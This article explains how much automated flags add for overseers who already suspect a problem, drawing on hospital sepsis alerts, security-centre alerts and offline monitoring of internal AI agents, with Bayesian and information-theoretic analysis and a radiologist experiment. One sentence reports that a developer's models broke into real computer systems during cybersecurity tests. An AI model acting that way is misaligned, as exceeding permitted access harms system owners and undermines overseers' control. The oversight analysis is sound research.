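# What automated warnings add to what overseers already suspect

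## Flags, prior suspicion and the usual measures of accuracy

Hospitals, computer-security teams and AI companies use software that looks for signs of trouble and reports them to a person. A flag is any automated signal that a case may need attention, including those called alerts, alarms or warnings. The overseer is the person who receives the flag and decides what to do about it.

In an invented example, a man of 70 comes into an emergency department with a fever, a racing pulse and low blood pressure. The doctor recognises sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and orders antibiotics at 10:10. At 10:40 the hospital's software, using the blood pressure readings and the first laboratory results, sends the doctor a sepsis flag. The flag is correct but changes nothing, because the doctor has already done everything it could have prompted. When the hospital later calculates the software's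 accuracy, it will still count this flag as a success.

The doctor's prior suspicion, meaning how likely the doctor thought sepsis was before seeing the flag, was close to certainty. The flag was therefore redundant, because it gave the doctor no new information about the patient. Hospitals and software makers mostly report stand-alone accuracy, which measures how well the flags match the truth without considering what the overseer already knows. A tool can score very well on this measure even if most of its correct flags go to people who didn't need them.

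### Who the overseers are and what they can see

The typical tool in hospitals is an early-warning score, which combines measurements such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure into one number. A score above some threshold prompts a closer look at the patient. The overseer is a nurse or doctor on the ward. *An electronic warning system helps to reduce the time to diagnosis* (Machado, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) describes a Brazilian hospital where sepsis flags went straight to the ward nurses' mobile devices. A nurse there may have taken the readings that set off the flag, and can also see signs that the score leaves out, such as confusion or grey skin. Staff often have plenty of time to notice these signs. *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm* reports that in an emergency department that tried out a sepsis alert, the flag came an average of 167 minutes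 after the patient arrived.

A security operations centre is the team that looks for attacks on an organisation's computers and responds to them. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the nine-person centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The overseer there is a security analyst with a dashboard that pools network events, system logs, lists of known hostile addresses and records from honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers). The analyst can in principle see a great deal before any given flag, but nine people cannot read it all. The network monitoring tool alone produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. So an analyst will usually have no particular suspicion about a machine until its first flag, and quite a lot by the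 second or third.

The newest setting is the AI company that uses its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running code and operating other software. A separate model, the monitor, reads transcripts of the agents' actions and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls this monitoring "offline" because the review comes after the agent has acted. Few cases reach human reviewers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported around 30 transcript summaries a week in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. By August the number was about 50 transcripts, according to the blog rud.is (2026).

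The researcher who opens one of those summaries will probably know nothing about the session beforehand. The employee who gave the agent its task may already suspect a problem, since Anthropic expects its staff to distrust the model's output and usually to review it. The researcher could learn about a bug from a flag a day after the employee found it. What the flag added therefore depends on which of them is considered the overseer.

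### Three meanings of "already knew"

An overseer who responds to a flag with "I already knew" may mean that they were sure of the problem, that they suspected it, or that it would have come out soon anyway. People mix up these meanings in conversation, but each implies a different baseline for judging the flag.

Certainty is the simplest case to deal with. The doctor in the invented case had made a decision and acted on it, so the baseline is that decision as it stood just before the flag, and the flag either changed it or did not. Certainty also tends to leave a timestamped trace, such as a prescription or a blocked network address, that a researcher can look for afterwards.

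A flag's contribution is harder to measure when the overseer already suspects a problem but isn't sure. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of sepsis at 30% and plans to wait an hour for another blood test. A flag might raise that estimate enough for the doctor to order antibiotics at once. How much the flag adds depends on how far the doctor's initial estimate was from the probability at which they would act, but medical notes and security tickets seldom record such estimates.

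An overseer may suspect nothing when a flag arrives, while a colleague is already due to check the patient at eleven o'clock. The flag is not redundant, because it gives the overseer new information, but it may still make no difference to the patient. To measure that difference, someone has to estimate the baseline, which in this case is what would have happened without the flag.

How quickly a warning must arrive varies a good deal. The staff at the Illinois centre detected 66% of successful attacks on the day they happened, but even that can be too slow. In one intrusion that Yang and colleagues reconstruct, the attacker got into a misconfigured database at 03:42 and was downloading files to the server by 03:44. An offline monitor checks an agent's actions only after they have happened, so its warning is in time only if it comes before the damage becomes permanent.

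The verdict on a tool can change depending on what counts as already knowing about a problem. Suppose a tool raises 100 correct flags. In 40 cases the overseer was already sure, in 30 the overseer had some suspicion, and in 30 the overseer had none, though 20 of those problems would have come to light in time. If only certainty counts as knowing, 60 of the flags were new. If suspicion also counts, 30 were new, and if eventual discovery counts too, only 10 were. That last figure may be too low, because in some of the 30 cases of suspicion the overseer might have dismissed the problem without the flag.

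### What the usual measures count

Evaluations of flagging tools draw on a small set of standard measures. The figures in *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm* are enough to illustrate most of them. The department had 5,657 emergency admissions, 178 of them for severe sepsis or septic shock, and the alert fired on 754. (Some of the counts below are worked back from percentages, so they are approximate.)

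| Measure | Definition | In this emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real cases that the tool flags | 142 of 178, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of cases without the problem that the tool flags | 612 of 5,479, or 11% |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that have the problem | 178 of 5,657, or about 3% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flags that turn out to be right | 142 of 754, or 19% |

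The fifth common measure, AUROC, applies to tools that produce a score and let the hospital choose the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUROC of 0.93 means the patient who later deteriorated had the higher score in 93 of 100 such pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Sensitivity, false-positive rate and base rate together fix the positive predictive value (PPV):

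$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

When the problem is rare, a small change in the false-positive rate can greatly change the PPV, the share of flags that are right, because that rate applies to nearly every case. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) shows this for patients on general wards, where the rate of deterioration is about 0.02 per patient-day. With a sensitivity of 99%, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 4% cuts the PPV from about two-thirds to one-third. The paper also compares two made-up scores. The one with the better AUROC (0.93 against 0.88) produces 16 flags a day per 100 patients, about one in nine of them right, while the other produces six, about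 one in three of them right. AUROC, which takes no account of the base rate, ranks the first score higher, though most wards would surely prefer the second.

That criticism is sound, and *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* adds that the conventional measures also don't show how many alarms staff will face or how long before the emergency a score begins to rise. But PPV, alarm counts and lead times still don't reflect what the nurse thought beforehand. Calculating any of the five measures requires knowing only what the tool produced in each case and whether the problem was real. If two hospitals had the same patients, readings and software, all five numbers would be identical, even if doctors at one had ordered antibiotics before every correct flag and nobody at the other suspected anything until the flag arrived.

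The outcome used to check a warning also doesn't show whether staff already suspected a problem. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 95 articles on such scores and found that they were most often designed to predict death. A high score before a death counts as correct even if the whole team was already at the bedside.

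The PPV formula does have a term that could reflect the overseer's knowledge, the base rate, which is the probability of the problem before the test. Romero-Brufau and colleagues remark that evaluators generally assume this equals the prevalence, the rate in the population tested. Their own example shows how much that assumption matters. An 18-year-old college student gave blood, and a very accurate screening test for HIV came back positive. One of the paper's authors started from the infection rate among female students of that age, 0.0002, and calculated that the probability she was infected was only about 4%. Had he known something about her that justified starting from 10%, the same result would have meant a probability of about 96%.

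The 19% figure for the emergency department has the same limitation. It is the right probability for someone who knows only that the patient was admitted and that the alert fired. A doctor who has examined the patient and puts the probability of sepsis at 90% should not lower that estimate to 19% on seeing the flag. The doctor would want to know the flag's marginal value, which is how much it can improve the decisions of someone who already has the doctor's information.

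Sensitivity can mislead when the list of real cases comes from the overseers. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that its employees had flagged independently, a sensitivity of 100% on those transcripts. GovAI objects that this result "tells us little" if employees catch only the obvious cases. This seems right, because a monitor that could find only what people had already found would get the same score.

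### Redundant flags and false alarms

Overseers who complain about useless flags do not always distinguish false alarms from redundant flags. A false alarm flags a case where there is no problem. The overseer spends time establishing this, and after enough false alarms may stop taking flags seriously. A redundant flag concerns a real problem, but the overseer spends time working out that it is one they already know about. The database intrusion in Illinois set off 1,069 alerts for one kind of login attempt from a single compromised server, and about 30 alerts of other kinds. They all came from a real attack, but an analyst who had understood the first few would have learned little from the rest about whether the server was compromised.

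False alarms and redundant flags are both useless, but false alarms lower the PPV while redundant flags raise it, because they are correct. A hospital that tunes its software for a high PPV may therefore make redundancy worse. If it raises the threshold until only patients in obvious shock set off the flag, nearly every flag will be correct, but nurses will almost always have noticed the shock already.

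False alarms and redundant flags also need different remedies. A better classifier is enough to reduce false alarms. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), on an AI agent that sorts emails reported as suspicious, found little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent judged harmless, and favours resolving those without an analyst. Such a filter can't remove redundant flags without some information about the overseer, for instance that the antibiotics are already on order.

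Some flags are hard to class as either true or false alarms. Security analysts use the term "benign trigger" for an alert that correctly matches a suspicious event with an acceptable explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because older systems depend on it. Yang and colleagues put 49% of the alerts in this category. The detection rule worked, but the analyst has nothing to do, so for their decision a benign trigger amounts to a false alarm. Only somebody who knows the organisation can recognise one. Something similar probably happened when Anthropic searched old chats for harmful biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that 757 of the 1,197 transcripts flagged as high risk came from the company's own teams. A reviewer who knew what those teams were working on would have had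 a likely explanation for many of them.

An overseer's dismissal of a flag doesn't prove that it was a false alarm. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers sometimes dismissed flags on flawed training environments (the practice tasks on which its models learn) as false positives, and that the flawed tasks stayed in use for longer as a result. Those flags were correct, and the reviewers needed them. A positive predictive value calculated from the reviewers' verdicts would have counted them as errors.

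Whether a flag is redundant depends on what a particular overseer already knows, and a tool can still be worth running even if all its important flags are redundant. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts after discovering that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about, and no others as severe. Those four flags were redundant, but the search also provided new evidence that there were no other incidents as severe. That evidence is only as reliable as the search's ability to detect incidents that nobody had yet noticed.

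## Theory of what a flag is worth to someone who already has evidence

A flag helps an overseer only if it leads to a better decision than they would have made without it. Economists and statisticians measure this help as a reduction in expected loss. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to people who receive advice from an AI system, and its definitions suit any flagging tool.

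### Value and marginal value

A signal is anything that carries information about a case, such as a laboratory result, a doctor's impression or a tool's output. Someone with no signal at all can do no better than choose the single action with the lowest expected loss, $L_0$. Someone who sees a signal S can choose a different action for each reading. The value of the signal is the largest cut in expected loss that this allows:

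$$v(S) = L_0 - \min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\delta(S))\big]$$

Here Y is the truth about the case, δ is a rule that gives an action for each reading, and L is the loss from taking that action when Y is the truth. The value can't be negative, because a person can always ignore the signal and do what they would have done without it.

Now let H stand for everything the overseer already knows and A for the tool's output. The stand-alone value v(A) is what the tool would be worth to someone who knew nothing else about the case. The marginal value is what it adds for the overseer:

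$$v(A|H) = v(A,H) - v(H)$$

A redundant flag has no marginal value, since H already contains everything the flag could reveal. In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, which covers software that alerts people in charge of army units and robots, Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2011) likewise held that information is worth nothing to a user who is already aware of it. They add that confirmation that a plan is on course can still be valuable, because it bears on the decision to continue. Such confirmation may agree with what the user believed, but it isn't redundant if the user was unsure.

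A flag that carries new information can also have zero marginal value, if no possible reading would change the decision. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) applies this principle to choosing what to show the Mission Control engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters. Its method assigns zero value to showing a further reading whenever the engineer's action would stay the same.

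### A worked example

Suppose an overseer is responsible for 1,000 cases, 50 of which are real problems. Without help, the overseer suspects 40 of the real problems (80%) and 95 of the harmless cases (10%), and misses the other 10 real problems. The tool has the same sensitivity (80%) and false-positive rate (10%). The overseer can check any case, and a check always finds the problem if there is one. Each check counts as a loss of 1, and other losses are measured on the same scale.

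If the tool reproduces the overseer's judgments, it flags exactly the 135 cases the overseer already suspects. Its sensitivity is still 80%, but its marginal value is zero, however harmful a missed problem would be.

Suppose instead that the tool and the overseer err independently. The tool is then as likely to flag a real problem that the overseer missed as one the overseer caught. It is also as likely to flag a harmless case that the overseer suspected as one the overseer did not. The 1,000 cases fall into four groups (the halves are averages).

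| Group | Real problems | Harmless cases | Chance that a case is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected and flagged | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Suspected, no flag | 8 | 85.5 | 9% |
| Flagged, no suspicion | 8 | 85.5 | 9% |
| Neither | 2 | 769.5 | 0.3% |

The tool flags 8 of the 10 problems the overseer missed and about 86 harmless cases the overseer had rightly passed over. If catching a problem is worth 20 checks, following up these flags takes 93.5 checks and the problems caught are worth 160, a net gain of 66.5 checks.

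Used alone, the same tool is worth 665. An overseer with no information would lose 1,000 whether they checked everything or nothing. An overseer who relied only on the tool would make 135 checks and miss 10 problems, losing 335 in total. An evaluation that ignored what the overseer already knew would therefore overstate the tool's contribution tenfold.

If a miss is only as bad as doing 10 extra checks, following up the extra flags is not worthwhile, because it would take 93.5 checks to prevent harm equivalent to 80. The tool is still useful, but only for deciding which suspicions to drop. Without it, the overseer would check all 135 suspected cases, 93.5 of which have no flag. Skipping those saves 93.5 checks but misses 8 real problems, which are as bad as 80 checks, so the net gain is 13.5 checks. A hospital that judged the tool by how many extra problems it found would see eight fewer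 and conclude that the tool had done harm.

The gain changes smoothly as a tool goes from copying the overseer to erring independently. A tool that copies the overseer on a random half of the cases and errs independently on the rest gains about 33 checks when a missed problem counts as much as 20 checks. A tool can do better than an independent one if it tends to be right where the overseer is wrong. In the extreme case, it flags all 10 of the problems the overseer missed, and the gain is 95 checks even if all 95 of its false flags fall on cases the overseer had dismissed. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that when the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, a person can choose a strategy that is guaranteed to improve expected utility.

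### When other evidence makes a flag worth more

A flag can be worth more to someone who already has evidence than to someone who has none. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. The doctor and the AI each recognise 70% of those who have it, wrongly suspect 1% of those who don't, and err independently. A positive verdict from either one raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. Two positive verdicts raise it to 83.1%.

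Suppose that treating a healthy person is exactly as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, so that treatment makes sense only when the probability of disease is above 50%. A doctor working alone would then never treat anyone for this disease, and neither would someone who relied on the AI alone, so each signal has a value of zero on its own. With both signals, the doctor would treat about 590 people in every million, 490 of them sick, and all of that benefit is the marginal value of adding one signal to the other.

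The same thing can happen in the 1,000-case example, depending on how serious a miss is. The table assumes that the tool errs independently and gives all values in checks.

| Cost of a miss | Best policy without the tool | Best policy with the tool | Stand-alone value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Check nothing | Check cases both suspected and flagged | 0 | 22.5 |
| 10 | Check suspected cases | Check cases both suspected and flagged | 265 | 13.5 |
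| 20 | Check suspected cases | Check cases suspected or flagged | 665 | 66.5 |
| 100 | Check everything | Check cases suspected or flagged | 0 | 571.5 |

A miss might be only twice as bad as a check if the check is drastic, such as taking a server offline. The overseer's 30% suspicion doesn't justify that, but suspicion and a flag together do. At the other extreme, an overseer who must not miss anything would check all 1,000 cases without the tool, and the tool helps by making it safe to skip most of them. The tool's marginal value falls to zero when a miss is about 11.7 times as bad as a check. The break-even point is then a 9% chance of a real problem, so neither an extra flag nor a missing one is worth acting on, even though the tool's information is new.

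Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove the general rule behind this pattern. One source of evidence can lower the value of another only if it could change the decision by itself. If the overseer's own evidence can't change the decision, v(H) is zero, so v(A|H) equals v(A,H), which is never less than the value of the flag alone. In the table, the overseer's suspicion alone doesn't change the decision when a miss costs 2 or 100, and the flag is worth more with the suspicion than without it. When a miss costs 10 or 20, the suspicion alone determines who gets checked, and the flag loses most of its value.

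Shah and colleagues conclude that sources compete only at the boundaries where decisions change. This is geometrically true, but less reassuring for flagging tools than it sounds. Hospitals employ doctors because their judgement changes what happens to patients, so most flags arrive where sources can compete.

A flag's value also depends on how it combines with the evidence the overseer already has. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, use the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading is worth less once she has seen the clouds. Temperature and dew point reveal little about rain separately but a lot together, because rain is likely when the two are close. Apart from trivial cases, they found no signals that lower each other's value in every decision problem, so you can't tell how much a tool will add from its inputs alone.

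Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a flag's marginal value to its stand-alone value can be any number from zero upwards. A higher benchmark score therefore does not guarantee that a tool will help an overseer more, because the tool may have improved only at recognising cases that people already recognise.

### Information in bits and the limits of yes/no alerts

Counting checks requires a price for each mistake. One way to avoid setting a price is to have the overseer report a probability and to score the report by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. A confident wrong answer scores very badly. Under this loss the value of a signal is its mutual information with the truth, and the marginal value is the conditional mutual information:

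$$v(A|H) = I(Y;A\,|\,H)$$

This is the average number of bits by which the flag reduces the overseer's remaining uncertainty. It is zero exactly when the flag is redundant.

Log loss is a poorer guide to usefulness because it counts every justified change in probability, including the rise from 30% to 77% on cases that the overseer was going to check anyway. In the 1,000-case example, the independent tool provides 0.089 bits per case on its own and adds 0.066 bits to what the overseer knows, about three-quarters as much. When usefulness is measured by better decisions about what to check, and a miss is as bad as 20 checks, the tool adds one-tenth of the value it has on its own.

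Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, give a principled reason for measuring a signal's benefit by conditional mutual information. They require that processing the data about the outcome, without losing anything relevant, should never increase the measured benefit. If the outcome has three or more possible values, conditional mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. But many other measures also meet it when the outcome has only two possible values, as in "problem or no problem", the usual question for a flag.

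The overseer in the example either suspects a case or does not, but real suspicion comes in degrees. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) calculates the most that a yes/no alert can add for someone with graded evidence. It measures how well a person or an alert can tell real problems from harmless cases by d′, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for the two. A person with a d′ of 1 who accepts a 10% false-positive rate catches about 39% of real problems. An equally good alert with independent errors could raise the combined d′ to about 1.3, enough to catch about 51%. An alert with a d′ of 0.5 would raise it only to 1.08, enough to catch about 42%.

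If the alert has a d′ of 2, the pair reaches 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. Combining the two therefore helps most when their abilities are similar. Meyer and Kuchar think real systems probably gain even less than this, because a person and an alert often work from correlated information.

### Counting the same evidence twice

All the values so far assume that the overseer makes the best possible use of the flag. To do that, they have to know how much its evidence overlaps with their own, and flags seldom come with that information.

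Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a problem at 30% and the tool raises a flag. The tool flags 80% of real problems and 10% of harmless cases, so a flag is eight times as likely on a real problem. If its errors are independent of the overseer's, the overseer should multiply the odds by eight:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.80}{0.10} \approx 3.43, \qquad \frac{3.43}{1+3.43} \approx 77\%$$

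That matches the first row of the table of four groups. But if the tool has only repeated the overseer's own evidence, the right answer is still 30%. An overseer who multiplies by eight anyway has counted the same evidence twice. People make this mistake, called correlation neglect, in laboratory experiments.

Whether the mistake does any damage again depends on the loss from a miss. If a miss is as bad as 20 checks, the mistake does no damage, because the overseer should check a suspected case whether the chance is 30% or 77%. If a miss is only as bad as 2 checks, the overseer should leave all 135 suspected cases alone. Misled by the redundant tool, the overseer instead makes 135 checks to prevent losses equal to 80, and ends up worse off by the equivalent of 55 checks.

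The copying tool's silence can mislead in the same way. If missing a problem is as bad as doing 100 checks, the overseer should check even the unsuspected cases, each of which has a 1.2% chance of being a real problem. An overseer who treats the silence as independent reassurance lowers that estimate to 0.3% and skips all 865 cases. This saves 865 checks but misses 10 problems, which is as bad as doing 1,000 checks.

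Amin and colleagues state the general relationship as a theorem. The benefit that a person actually gets from a tool is its marginal value minus a behavioural penalty:

$$\text{realised benefit} = v(A|H) - \mathbb{E}\big[L(\delta^{*},\hat{\delta})\big]$$

Here δ* is the best decision given both signals and δ̂ is the decision the person makes. For Bregman losses, such as squared error and log loss, the penalty is the average distance between the two decisions, as measured by the loss itself. For other losses, such as a count of checks, the same subtraction works, but the penalty is just the extra loss from choosing δ̂ instead of δ*.

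A redundant flag has no marginal value, so any effect it has on decisions must come from the penalty. Under log loss, the double counting in the example adds about 0.109 bits of loss per case. The overseer's own suspicion had reduced the loss by only 0.089 bits, so they would have scored better by reporting the base rate of 5% every time.

The theorem does not specify how large the penalty is in practice. A designer also cannot adjust the theorem's two terms independently because, as Amin and colleagues point out, people may misuse a tool with high marginal value more badly than one with low marginal value.

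### Low, middle and high overlap

To see how the balance shifts as a tool improves, Amin and colleagues turn to a simpler model. A person has to estimate an unknown quantity, and the loss is the squared error. The evidence consists of many small cues, all equally informative. The person has some of them, the tool has some, and the overlap λ is the share of the tool's cues that the person also has. The person weighs everything correctly except for treating the tool's evidence as independent of their own. Their expected loss with the tool is

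$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

Here T is the sum of three precisions, where a precision is one divided by a variance. τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows in advance, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the tool's. With no overlap the loss would be 1/T, and overlap raises it by the proportion given in the second term in the brackets.

If τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the person's loss without the tool is 0.5. A weak tool with a precision of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.67 has a marginal value of about 0.009, so a perfect user would gain slightly from it. The penalty for double counting is about 0.020, so the actual user ends up 0.011 worse off than without the tool.

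As the tool becomes more precise, the best arrangement changes in one of three ways. For the same values of τ₀ and τ_H, the paper's formulas give these ranges of tool precision.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with tool is best | Tool alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Middle (0.67) | Up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | Up to 1 | Never | Above 1 |

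The boundary between low and middle overlap is one-half. Below it the tool brings more new cues than old ones, and even a careless user gains from a weak tool. Above it a weak tool does harm until its precision passes $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$. The boundary between middle and high overlap depends on the person's expertise:

$$\bar{\lambda} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)}$$

It is 0.75 with the values used here. Beyond that, the person using the tool does worse than the better of the two would alone.

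A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the tool than without it, so in this model the tool does harm only when people misuse it. Even for that person, the tool adds less as the overlap rises and as their own expertise grows.

Buying a better version of the tool may not reduce overlap much. If each new version draws more cues at random from the same pool of data, the proportions of old and new evidence stay roughly constant, and so does λ. A sepsis tool that uses the same charts as the nurses would need a new source of data, such as another sensor, to reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues also suggest training tools specifically to predict what people miss.

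These patterns depend on strong simplifications. The modeled person ignores overlap completely, never learns from experience, and can act on the tool alone, which is not a real option on most wards. The exact boundaries are therefore not predictions for any hospital. In practice, a weak tool with high overlap is probably still the most dangerous combination for someone who double-counts.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes/no decisions and adds trust, a factor β by which people scale the tool's evidence up or down. When people ignore overlap, a more capable tool can lower their accuracy once λ exceeds 1 − β/2. This limit is one-half at full trust (β = 1), as before, and rises as trust falls, because counting evidence twice does less damage when a person discounts it.

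They estimated trust from ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust the limit would be about 0.86, so double counting would seldom cause a better tool to make results worse. Teaching people to trust a tool more could therefore make results worse where overlap is high. The experiment had fairly little overlap, so they could not measure precisely how well people allowed for it.

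### What the definition takes for granted

The definition of v(A|H) applies to one decision-maker at one moment, with a known loss. An AI company's safety researcher and the employee who ran the agent have different values of H, so the same flag has a different marginal value for each. The definition also leaves out any effect of a flag other than informing that decision, such as giving a nurse the authority to call a doctor.

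The formula takes the overseer's knowledge as it stands when the flag arrives, so the same sepsis flag could be worth a great deal at 10:00 and nothing at 10:40, depending on what the overseer has learned in between. The formula also doesn't account for overseers who examine cases less carefully because they expect the tool to catch problems. Their own evidence would then be worth less, and the tool's marginal value could rise without any improvement in the decisions they make with it.

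Reading a flag also takes time, which the formula leaves out. Horvitz and Barry subtract the loss caused by the delay, so showing an engineer more information can have a negative net value. In the 1,000-case example, the tool raises 135 flags. If reading each one took half as much effort as a check, reading them all would subtract 67.5, slightly more than the gain of 66.5 when a miss counts as a loss of 20.

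Hospitals and security teams rarely state how many needless checks they would accept to prevent one miss. Without that figure, it is usually impossible to say which of two tools is worth more. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) works out when one signal is more valuable than another regardless of a person's preferences and what else they know. Every reading of the better signal must either reveal the truth or let the person work out the other signal's reading. A numerical risk score meets this condition when compared with a yes/no flag derived from it. One company's sepsis tool would almost never meet it when compared with another's, so the better choice may differ from one ward to the next.

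H is the hardest quantity to obtain. Organisations do record the decisions people made before they saw the AI's output, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use these in place of H in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They fit one statistical model that predicts the truth from those decisions and another that also uses the AI's output, then compare the best payoff each model allows. If the loss is uncertain, they repeat the comparison across all scoring rules that reward honest probabilities.

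This substitution changes what "already knew" means. If a doctor overlooks a blood pressure reading on the chart, a flag based on that reading adds nothing to the information the doctor has. It may still add a lot to the doctor's decision, and the measure Guo and colleagues propose would count that contribution. Wilkins and colleagues similarly separate the value of information from the value of an alert, which can be high for old information the user may have forgotten.

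Recorded decisions can also hide how strongly someone already suspected a problem. A doctor who puts the chance of sepsis at 5% and one who puts it at 40% may both decide to wait for another test, even though a flag would give them very different amounts of information.

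## Experiments on people who combine a flag with their own judgement

Some experiments avoid the problem of unrecorded suspicion by asking people for a probability before and after they see a tool's output. The researchers also have the right answer, or a reasonable substitute for it, so they can estimate how much the tool could have added and how much it did add.

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

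*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients from Stanford. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They always saw the patient's chest X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which made four conditions. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

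The AI, called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each finding, based on the X-ray alone. Its evidence therefore overlapped with the radiologist's, but only the radiologist had the patient's history.

Most participants (159) read each patient once, in one of the four conditions. The 33 in Vietnam read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier reading. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it. The results were broadly similar in all three groups, so giving a first opinion probably did not change how people used the AI.

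Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital, who had the patient's history as well as the X-ray, as the correct answer. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those five. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own would have reached 0.88, so most participants had a lot to gain. Seeing the history reduced their average error (the gap between the probability they gave and the experts' verdict) by 4%, but seeing the AI's predictions had no significant effect. The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account, since their probabilities were 18% closer to those predictions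 when they could see them.

The AI's gains and losses cancelled out on average. It helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when its prediction was in the middle range, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there. Extra information can't make people worse off on average if they use it correctly, so the harm must have come from how the radiologists used it.

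### Too little weight, and the wrong kind

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how a radiologist's probability p changes when the AI's prediction arrives:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{with AI}}}{1-p_{\text{with AI}}} = d\cdot\log\frac{p_{\text{alone}}}{1-p_{\text{alone}}} + b\cdot\log(\text{likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction})$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. For someone who combines the evidence correctly, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio allows for what the radiologist has already seen in the X-ray. The researchers compared this with a version in which the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, and the second version fitted the data much better. Its estimates were 0.88 for d and only 0.26 for b, so the radiologists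 gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. That is close to the weight Kong and colleagues estimated in ChatBench.

The two mistakes don't offset each other, even though ignoring overlap usually means giving a tool too much weight. The overseer in the theory section started at 30% and received a flag that was eight times as likely when there was a real problem as when there wasn't. With the radiologists' values of b and d, that overseer would end up at about 45%. This is far below the correct 77% if the tool errs independently, but above the correct 30% if the tool merely repeats what the overseer knows.

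Ignoring overlap can also move a person in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have cloudy patches in the lungs, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having them. Taken alone, that is mild evidence that the patches are there. But a radiologist who put the chance at 60% from the same X-ray should probably lower that estimate, because the AI would normally give a higher figure for an X-ray that looked so suspicious. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal user would have lowered them.

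Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect the AI's evidence. A negative number in the table means the error was smaller with the AI.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in radiologists' average error | Estimated change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence looks weaker than it is | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Evidence looks stronger than it is | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
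| Evidence points the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. The ideal user's changes add up to a reduction of about 0.08 from an average error of about 0.22. Some of that reduction may come from correcting the radiologists' own probabilities, but the results suggest that the AI's predictions had considerable marginal value and that the radiologists, on average, got none of it.

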